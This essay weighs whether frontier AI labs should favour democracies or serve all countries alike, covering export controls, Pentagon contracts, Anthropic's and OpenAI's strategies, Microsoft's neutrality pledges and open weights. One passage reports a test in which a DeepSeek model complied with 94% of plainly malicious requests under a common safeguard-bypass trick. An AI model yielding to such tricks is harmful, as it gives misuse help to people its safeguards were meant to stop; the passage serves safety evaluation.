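# Should Frontier AI Labs Take Sides Between Nations? The Arguments, and What They Mean for Safety, Release and Access

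## What it means for an AI lab to take sides

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Advanced models can write software, analyze intelligence and find weaknesses in computer networks, so governments want them for their armed forces and economies, and many would prefer that their rivals not have them. A lab takes sides when it uses its products, policies or public statements to give one state or group of states an advantage over another. It is neutral to the extent that it gives states the same access, terms and support.

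Most of the argument concerns the United States and China. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. US policy under both parties has since used race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one nation will win.

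### What a lab can withhold

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Most leading American labs keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can check who a customer is, refuse a request or close an account. The maker of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the file and run it.

Meta had prohibited military use of its open-weight model, Llama, but Chinese researchers used it to develop a model for military purposes, as reported in Semafor's *US defense agencies, industry expands AI use with tech companies' backing* (2024). Meta then allowed US defence and security agencies to use Llama in 2024, but it still had no practical way to stop unfriendly militaries from using it.

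The abilities of closed models also spread, though more slowly, through distillation. A developer asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives it some of the same abilities. The developer can do this with just an account, without stealing the model itself, which is one reason labs care who holds accounts.

Governments can also withhold technology through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chips are much easier to control than files because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories. A January 2025 US rule would have extended licensing to the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced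 that May that it would not enforce the rule.

US law also recognises deemed exports, in which nothing crosses a border. If an engineer from Shanghai, on a work visa in San Francisco, opens a file of controlled source code, the law treats the employer as having exported that code to China. A colleague with a green card could read the same file freely. Frontier labs recruit researchers from all over the world, so a strict control on model technology would limit what they could share with some of their own staff.

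### Five ways of taking sides

A lab can take sides by lobbying for measures against a rival state. Anthropic, for example, publicly supports strong export controls to keep authoritarian countries from developing frontier AI. Other lobbying cites a rival state only as an argument against regulation at home. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, a campaign site paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead, according to Transformer.

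A lab can refuse customers by country or by ownership. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), but a Chinese firm could still buy through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by barring any entity that companies from unsupported regions own by more than half, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates. A Singapore company with a 60% owner in Shenzhen, for example, can no longer buy. Anthropic's stated reason was national security, but the notice also mentions the risk that such firms would use distillation and compete with American and allied technology companies, so the ban serves a commercial interest too.

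The most conspicuous way for a lab to take sides is to supply its own country's military. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The sums were small for everyone involved. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) compared the combined $800 million ceiling with OpenAI's $10 billion in annualised revenue and a Pentagon budget of roughly a trillion dollars. These four contracts alone can hardly have drawn the labs in.

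A lab can also take sides by giving allies earlier or better access. OpenAI (2026) says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test advanced models. When these bodies test a model before release, two allied governments learn what it can do before other governments know it exists. This advantage is modest if everyone gets the model a few weeks later, but large if the lab keeps the model from the public and chooses which countries' banks and power companies may use it to find their own security flaws.

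Finally, a lab can build a national viewpoint into the model itself. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". American labs prefer the word "democratic", but *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) points out that the labs do not specify what would make a platform democratic. A foreign buyer cannot tell whether the word describes the model's answers, the company's home country or its sales policy.

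### Four kinds of neutrality

Equal access means customers in every country can use the model. Equal terms means everyone who can use it gets the same prices, safeguards and contract conditions. A lab does not offer equal terms if it lets its own country's defence ministry switch off filters that apply to every other customer, even if it sells to every country. Staying out of armed conflict means doing no war-fighting work for any army, including its own country's. Independence means no state can direct what the lab builds or whom it serves.

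A lab can easily have some of these without the others. Suppose a lab in Oslo sells one model to every country at the same price and under the same rules. The Norwegian navy asks for help planning missile strikes, and the lab agrees and offers the same service to any other navy that wants it. Access and terms are still equal, but the lab is now involved in armed conflict, perhaps on both sides of the same war. If the lab instead turns every navy away but cuts off its Russian customers because the Norwegian government orders it to, it stays out of armed conflict but no longer offers equal access or acts independently.

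So "is this lab neutral?" is a bad question until somebody says which kind is meant.

### Why the choice is not wholly the lab's

States can press a lab in several ways, and the gentlest is to buy from it. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that nine AI companies with Pentagon ties had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their defence work in the last fiscal year. A government that buys on this scale can ask for contract terms and punish refusal. In early 2026, Anthropic declined to accept "any lawful use", a term that lets a government customer use a model for every purpose the law allows. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and their contractors' work.

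Export law lets the US government restrict a lab's dealings with foreign customers and, through the deemed-export rule, with foreign staff. Emergency powers go further. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, block dealings with foreign persons. Even a lab with a sincere policy of equal access would have to abandon it if it received such an order.

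China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Anthropic has argued that legal duties like this make it hard for companies under Chinese control to resist pressure to cooperate, wherever they operate and whatever their managers want. Anthropic competes with some of those companies, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches in practice. American firms must also obey lawful orders from their own security agencies, but they can at least sue their government in public, as Anthropic did over the supply-chain label.

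States and AI companies both have reasons to work together, so the companies are not simply being bullied into it. Reis draws on international political economy to argue that governments often have more reason to rely on powerful firms than to constrain them, since the firms add to national power. The firms also invest in the relationship. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that defence lobbying spending by the nine companies it examined rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which is still far below what traditional arms makers spend.

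### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2026

Defence money funded Silicon Valley's early growth. By the 2000s its leading companies were selling to consumers and had largely lost interest in the Pentagon, and many of their engineers distrusted it. Project Maven made that distrust public.

Google had a contract to help with Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, which could improve the targeting of strikes. After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". A dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March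 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had still not promised to forgo other military AI contracts.

The AI principles that Google published a week later support this point. The company pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These principles only partly commit Google to staying out of armed conflict. They don't address equal access or equal terms, and they left Google free to help the US armed forces and no others.

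In the same year OpenAI adopted a Charter that seems to go much further. OpenAI promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wrote that it was concerned about a late race that would leave no time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter names no country and does not restrict this clause to American projects, but it does not promise equal access either. Somebody who thinks humanity will be best off if the United States wins can sincerely endorse it, and so can somebody who thinks the race is the danger. Much of the later dispute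 is about what "benefits all of humanity" requires when states are rivals.

The turn towards defence began in January 2024, when OpenAI quietly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, while keeping one on developing or using weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), observed that the new wording emphasised compliance with the law, whereas the old wording had ruled out military use altogether. Two years later the Pentagon was asking labs to accept legal compliance as the standard.

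By the end of 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all moved into US defence and security work. Meta opened Llama to US security agencies on 4 November, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the defence software firm Palantir on 7 November, according to GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here*. Within weeks, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the deal as a way to protect US military personnel, in a statement quoted in New Atlas' *OpenAI, Meta, and Anthropic partner with US military and its allies*. Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, found commercial reasons for the shift: models cost enormous sums to build, the Pentagon pays well and for years, and layoffs had made employees less willing to protest. Patriotism had also become popular again among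 investors.

In February 2025, Google changed its AI principles and dropped a pledge that had limited what it would build for weapons and surveillance, Fortune (2025) reported. In Google's *Responsible AI*, a post about the update, the executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika did not mention the dropped pledge. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that supports national security. The update kept a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

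The main events of 2026 followed quickly:

- Early in the year Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over "any lawful use", and OpenAI and xAI accepted such terms.
- In the spring Google agreed to similar terms for classified military networks. Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest, later about a thousand, and the company held firm, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.
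- In April Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's mission without the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project.
- In June OpenAI called for the US government to play a leading role in setting international standards, and suggested that policymakers consider international governance bodies for frontier AI.
- The same month brought a US export directive that bears on access to models from abroad.
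- In September, Axios reported, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

### Three positions

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what a lab should do with its freedom. Some want labs to help democracies stay ahead, because they think someone will lead and it matters a great deal who does. Others want labs to supply all countries alike, because they think no single government should be able to ration a general technology. A third group rejects the race itself and wants labs to stop promoting it and work for agreement between the rivals.

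## The case for helping democracies stay ahead

People who want labs to help democracies stay ahead expect AI to become powerful enough, within a few years, to decide wars and keep dictators in office. If they are right, it matters a great deal which country builds it first. The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China that builds on essays by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Google have reached the same conclusion but have argued for it in much less detail.

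Supporters argue that AI will soon shift military power and make mass repression easy, and that the country that leads will shape the rules for everyone. They add that China is the only authoritarian state near the frontier, and that a clear lead would give democracies time to work on safety and more leverage in negotiations. They conclude that the labs should help secure that lead, since their models make up much of it.

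### Why it would matter who leads

A dictatorship needs many people to read intercepted mail, make arrests and fire on crowds, and some of them will refuse. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could do this work without refusing. He imagines drone swarms that follow every citizen, software that reads all of a country's communications and lists the disloyal, and propaganda that adapts to one person over years.

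Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This surveillance is good evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party is willing to do. But the agencies built the system before today's frontier models existed, so it is hard to tell how much more repression a lead in such models would allow.

The military argument rests on what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that each match a leading human expert. *Policy on the AI Exponential* supposes that a state has 100 million of them and assigns ten million each to strategy, making drones, weapons research and other work. A rival three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In the earlier essay, Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would restore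 the balance, because a powerful enough AI might find hidden submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that neither may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

The hacking ability of current models supports the case for keeping democracies ahead, even if AI never becomes a "country of geniuses." Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure before anyone there had fixed the flaws.

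The claim that the leader will shape the rules has weaker support. Presumably other countries would run their banks and hospitals on the leader's technology and adopt its standards. But that influence goes to whoever sells the most, which is not always whoever has the best model. Anthropic itself describes a future in which China wins over much of the world with models that are slightly worse but much cheaper.

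The argument focuses on China because Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among possible abusers of AI, whom he ranks by their access to it, their political power and their record of repression. North Korea is more repressive but has no significant AI industry, and other undemocratic states may host large data centres but do not build frontier models. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

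### What a lead would buy

If American labs were 18 months ahead, they could test a finished model for six months and still release it a year before any Chinese equivalent. If they were three months ahead, the same delay would put China ahead. Amodei therefore describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going, though by the autumn of 2026 he was calling for governments to pace frontier development.

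Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading labs there had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse by customers and are little evidence of whether either country's labs could keep control of a much more capable system.

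A lead also doesn't by itself make American labs careful, because they compete with each other. If OpenAI spends six months on testing, Anthropic or Google can overtake it in three, however far behind DeepSeek is. Amodei responds that industry standards and regulation should handle the race within democracies. The safety argument for a lead is therefore an argument for a lead plus regulation, and a company that asks for a lead while fighting regulation is following only half of it.

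A lead is also supposed to give democracies bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks will go best when the United States has a large advantage, since China would then have more to gain from a deal. Critics reply that a country whose rivals are openly trying to hold it back may race harder instead.

### From an entente to a coalition with entry rules

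The plan for getting the lead is older than the 2028 paper. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its models quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would then have military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot for any country that backed its efforts to promote democracy. He compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same deal. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei called the plan his current guess, and he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy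 unless people fought for that.

Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to American ones on some tasks, and many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hardly a hundred billion dollars' worth. If China could not get millions of chips, he reasoned, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. With enough chips, China would have it too and might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses.

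A footnote in the essay says that China should still enjoy the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that the aim is only to prevent its military dominance. The footnote doesn't explain how a country could get those benefits without the models, when the same model can design both drugs and weapons.

The strategy also has supporters outside the labs. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. In the Hoover Institution edition (2024), they insist that the plan must serve the whole coalition, not just American national security, because other leaders will also put their own countries first. Three co-authors have connections to the labs, however. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Amodei has thanked two others for comments on his drafts.

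There is also an economic case for a coalition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a group could pool its land, power generation, capital and supply chains. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, so an ally that can connect a site to the grid quickly is worth having even if its power is expensive.

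American leadership of the coalition complicates the case for helping it. American firms design the best chips, American labs build the best models, and American law controls who may buy the chips, so a lab that helps "democracies" mostly helps whoever governs in Washington. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, complains that Amodei describes the terrible power of AI and then works to hand it to the US military, under a president who had just invaded another country. AI companies do not always keep their distance from the government, either. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the Trump administration "incredibly accessible" in an interview for Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

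Amodei accepts part of this objection. He argues that a handful of officials with a drone army would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, whether in Washington or Beijing. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the entente has become a coalition with entry rules. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, but would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei would admit less democratic countries that met these standards, and ideally the whole world.

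The rules would restrain a small member much better than a large one. The other members could cut off Portugal's chips if it began AI surveillance of its whole population, but they couldn't realistically expel the United States for doing the same. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have some leverage, since Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories produce the most advanced chips, but using it would probably break up the coalition. The remaining checks on the United States would be American law and the labs' own willingness to refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon over "any lawful use", so a lab can support helping democracies stay ahead without doing everything its government asks.

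### The two futures in Anthropic's paper

In its May 2026 paper Anthropic put a date on the strategy. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues that policy decisions made in 2026 will determine who leads in it. It sees competition on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries build the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries put AI to use most effectively in business and government.
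- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important factor in staying ahead, partly because better models also win customers. It says little about resilience, even though a country whose voters turn against AI could lose its lead regardless of what China does.

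In the paper's first scenario, the United States tightens its controls, and American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American lab makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find customers only in a small group of autocracies, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than democracies adopt theirs, including in its hacking units, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

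The main difference between these futures is computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs nevertheless remain close to the frontier. Anthropic puts them "at least several months" behind and credits their talent, but also smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Current export controls do not prevent this because they cover chip sales, not remote use.

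Anthropic therefore asks policymakers for three things. The first is to close the gaps in the controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The second is a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal, along with help for labs in detecting them. The third is for the government to promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before Chinese suppliers reach them.

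A lead of 12 to 24 months is believable, although Anthropic does not show how it converts an advantage in chips into months. It cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. In 2025 Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a country with one eleventh of the computing power would reach the same level about 21 months later, since fourfold yearly gains take about 1.73 years to reach a factor of 11. If its computing power also doubled every year, the delay would be about 14 months. These rough estimates assume that Chinese labs learn each new method as soon as American ones do, and the gap would be longer if they learn it later.

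The claim that a two-year lead would turn into lasting power is much weaker. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but its first scenario ends with something very like one. The lead attracts allies who strengthen it, and the democratic order is safe through the transition. Yet China gets comparable models a year or two later in that scenario. For the advantage to last, something that China cannot undo would have to happen before then, and Anthropic never explains what. Amodei's essays are more careful. In 2024 he wrote only that democracies "may be able to" make their advantage durable. In 2025 he called it unclear whether a world with one leader would last. In 2026 he wrote that chip controls would delay China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips.

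AI that does AI research might supply the missing step in the argument. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. If its models then help to design their successors, a one-year lead could grow to two or three. This is the best reply available to Anthropic, but it works only if the lead grows faster than methods spread through channels such as published papers, staff who change jobs, and the distillation that Anthropic complains about.

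Supporters can also argue for only a temporary lead. A two-year lead might be enough to repair the software in power stations and hospitals, agree on safety standards and negotiate with Beijing, even if China caught up afterwards. This modest version is far easier to defend, and it still gives a reason for chip controls. But it is hard to reconcile with the hope of permanent advantage, because a lab that uses a year of its lead to be cautious can't also use that year to extend the lead.

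Some critics reject the choice between the two futures. 404 Media, a technology news site, answered the DeepSeek essay by saying that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only options. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente would damage even America's security.

### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

OpenAI makes a more openly commercial version of the argument. In the company's March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) defined democratic AI by three principles: free competition; freedom for users and developers to direct their tools within common safety standards; and no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states. Because these principles don't require elections, a monarchy could qualify for the best access to American technology by using AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom.

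Two months later OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, initially aiming for ten projects. A partner government gets a data centre on its own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and a start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. In return it invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which began in Texas. OpenAI coordinates the partnerships with the US government. One guiding principle in OpenAI's security plan for the programme is that the world's most advanced AI infrastructure should stay in America, so the partners share in the technology but not on equal terms.

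The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, and thanked President Trump for making the deal possible. The site would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes the country as "Not Free" and scores it 18 out of 100, according to the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. The Christian Science Monitor (2025) had already called the meaning of "democratic AI" elusive. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI would provide the engine and its partners the steering, which suggests that the AI would be about as democratic as the partner's government.

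OpenAI's answer, according to Lehane, is that if the United States does not move fast, the money now looking for AI projects will go to ones that the Chinese Communist Party backs and shapes. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also admits that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It promises to consider their human rights record, their oversight and the risks of each use, and says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a partner keeps departing from its principles. Under these principles, which are more candid than the launch announcement, democracy counts in a partner's favour but is not required.

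OpenAI still claims a duty to all of humanity, as its Charter promises, and uses the same principles to reconcile that duty with taking sides. It argues that human rights and the rule of law would suffer everywhere if authoritarian states had advanced AI and democracies did not. Google has explained its position in much less detail. Hassabis and Manyika wrote in Google's 2025 post that democracies should lead, but did not say how large a lead they wanted, what it would achieve or what Google would give up to get it.

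### Chips, the Gulf and the companies' own interests

The companies disagree about what it takes to stay ahead. They argued over the "diffusion rule", a January 2025 export rule that the Trump administration later declined to enforce. The rule placed few restrictions on close allies, limited chip purchases by a large middle tier of countries, and put strict controls on adversaries.

In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic asked for a tighter rule. A buyer in a middle-tier country could get about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would split large orders to stay under that limit. Some smugglers had hidden processors in false pregnancy bumps, and others had packed chips with live lobsters. But Anthropic also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more under agreements between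 governments.

Anthropic also wanted to stop sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, according to Fortune (2025). Google, itself an American cloud company, accepted the rule's security goals but complained of "disproportionate burdens" on such companies. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one, abolish the caps there, and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips. OpenAI also supports strict controls on China, so it disagrees with Anthropic mostly about how to treat other countries.

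OpenAI wants as much of the world as possible to build on American technology, but Amodei rejects that argument when people use it to justify selling chips to China. He compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He is also cautious about the Gulf, warning that a government could seize a very large data centre on its territory and use the AI inside for its own purposes. So he advises care wherever the rule of law is weak, though he sees some case for such sites if companies from democracies control them. He is less cautious about Gulf investment, since Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round.

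Each company's idea of the national interest looks suspiciously close to its commercial interest. Google rents out computing power and wanted fewer limits on renting it. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) observed that OpenAI needs customers abroad for its huge investments to pay off. Lehane also cited China when he asked for protection from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted work. He warned that without that freedom, the race was "effectively over". CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Invokes Chinese Competition in Call for Lighter AI Regulations* identified looser regulation as the central aim of OpenAI's submission. Anthropic does not sell the chips it wants to restrict, and a law against distillation would protect its products from cheap imitations.

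An argument can be correct even when it benefits the company making it, so it is more useful to ask whether the company also supports the parts that hurt its interests. Anthropic has given up sales to Chinese-owned firms, and Amodei reports that many people told him to stop arguing for regulation and chip controls because the government might retaliate. He adds that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in the year it ignored that advice, so speaking up had done the company little harm by then. The Pentagon's later decision to label it a supply-chain risk was more serious. A comparable sacrifice is hard to find in OpenAI's 2025 submission, where nearly every request would cut the company's costs or enlarge its market.

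## The case for serving all countries alike

Supporters of neutrality point out that most of what AI does, such as reading scans or fixing software, is as useful in China as in the United States. They also doubt that a company can help one government against another and remain a supplier that both can trust. Microsoft, which now sells to the Pentagon, made the best-known version of this case before today's models existed.

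### Microsoft's Digital Switzerland

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), a speech to a security conference, that the technology industry should become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland". States had begun to hack private companies, as North Korea did to Sony in 2014 over a comedy film. Companies owned the cables, servers and laptops under attack, and their engineers were the first to respond. Smith wanted governments to sign a convention protecting civilians from state hacking in peacetime. Companies would promise to help customers in every country and to refuse any government's request to help attack them.

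His reasoning was commercial as well as moral. Every government, whatever its politics, needs computers it can rely on, and it can rely on a foreign supplier only if that supplier never helps anyone attack it. But the post that accompanied the speech, Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), asked for neutrality only "when it comes to cybersecurity".

In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and HP, turned the idea into a pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their users and customers everywhere from cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motive, and not to "help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere".

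The second promise is narrower than Smith's. He had ruled out helping to attack any customer, and many of Microsoft's customers are governments. The signatories ruled out only attacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, so an American signatory could help its government break into a foreign ministry without breaking the pledge. The text doesn't define "innocent". PC Gamer's *Dozens of tech firms sign pact promising to protect citizens from cyberattacks* noted that the pledge did not appear to cover the kind of spying Edward Snowden had revealed.

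SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Tech Accord* reported that the signatories set no targets or penalties, and that Google and Amazon had not joined. When asked whether the companies would defy the American, British or Australian government, Smith replied that the biggest attacks came from elsewhere and talked about North Korea. But a neutral company has to be able to say whether it would defy those governments.

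Microsoft's later decisions give a partial answer. Six months after the Accord, in *Technology and the US military* (2018), it promised American forces "the best technology that we create" and defended its bid to run the Pentagon's cloud computing. A year later it won that contract, worth up to $10 billion (Harney, 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*), but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

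In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure Europeans who worried that Washington might cut them off. Its president, Brad Smith, promised to fight any order to suspend cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary, Newsday (2025) reported. If Microsoft lost, its European partners would be able to use code stored in Switzerland, he said in an Associated Press report carried by Value the Markets. Eight days after making these commitments, Microsoft published a post titled "Winning the AI race: Strengthening U.S. capabilities in computing and innovation".

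These decisions are easier to reconcile if we separate the kinds of neutrality involved. Microsoft promised to defend all its customers, which it can do while equipping the US Army. It never promised to stay out of armed conflict, and its Russian customers learned that a war could end their equal access. Its promise to Europe is about independence, and nobody has tested it yet. A company can sue its government, but if it loses, it must obey unless it has already put people and code beyond that government's reach.

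### Shared benefits and customers' trust

Many uses of AI take nothing away from anyone. If a model helps a hospital in Henan detect a tumour, no patient in Ohio is worse off, and a drug that a Chinese chemist finds with an American model will work in Ohio too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against US policy on Chinese AI, argues that the policy's designers almost never count such gains but give great weight to a military advantage that is still speculative. Ignoring these gains is hard to reconcile with a lab's promise to benefit all of humanity, since about one person in six lives in China.

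Computer security is a good example of a shared benefit. The same operating systems run in Iran and the United States, so a patch protects both countries if both receive it. Attacks can also spread beyond their intended targets. NotPetya, which Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk.

Shutting out a whole country also tends to hurt the wrong people, because a security ministry can open accounts through a front company abroad and a village doctor can't. This argument works best for uses that nobody worries about. But a state preparing for war also gains from better logistics and a richer economy, and a lab that sells to everyone will contribute something to both.

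Labs also have a more selfish reason to be neutral, which is that they need customers to trust them. A bank in Jakarta that builds its fraud checks on an American model risks being cut off by Washington in a later dispute. The more a lab talks about winning for America, the riskier that choice looks, and the bank could download a Chinese model instead. Microsoft told Europeans that its business was "critically dependent" on keeping their trust.

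But customers can trust a supplier that takes sides if it takes their side. Poland, for example, buys American fighter jets knowing that Lockheed Martin sides with the United States and its allies. The argument from trust is therefore strongest for countries such as Indonesia, India and Brazil, which want good relations with both the United States and China.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Publishing a model's weights is the most reliable way to keep a promise of equal access, because the lab can't take them back. Suppose a lab in Paris releases a model in March and France quarrels with Egypt in June. The French government can order the lab to stop serving Egyptians online, but users in Cairo already have the weights and can run the model on their own machines.

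Countries can be treated unequally even when they all have access to the same model file. Users need chips to run it, and the lab can keep its next model closed. Licences can also discriminate. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gave people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that could read images.

A lab that releases a model's weights also gives up its power to enforce any rules on the model's use, as Meta did with Llama. If the model turns out to give real help to people making biological weapons, the lab can't recall it. Open weights are therefore a good way to share a model only if it is safe in anyone's hands.

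### The trade argument

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier labs use, makes the best-known commercial case for selling widely. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argues that China will develop AI with or without American chips. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will write software for them and help pay for Nvidia's next designs. If they can't, Huawei will have a huge market to itself and a strong reason to catch up.

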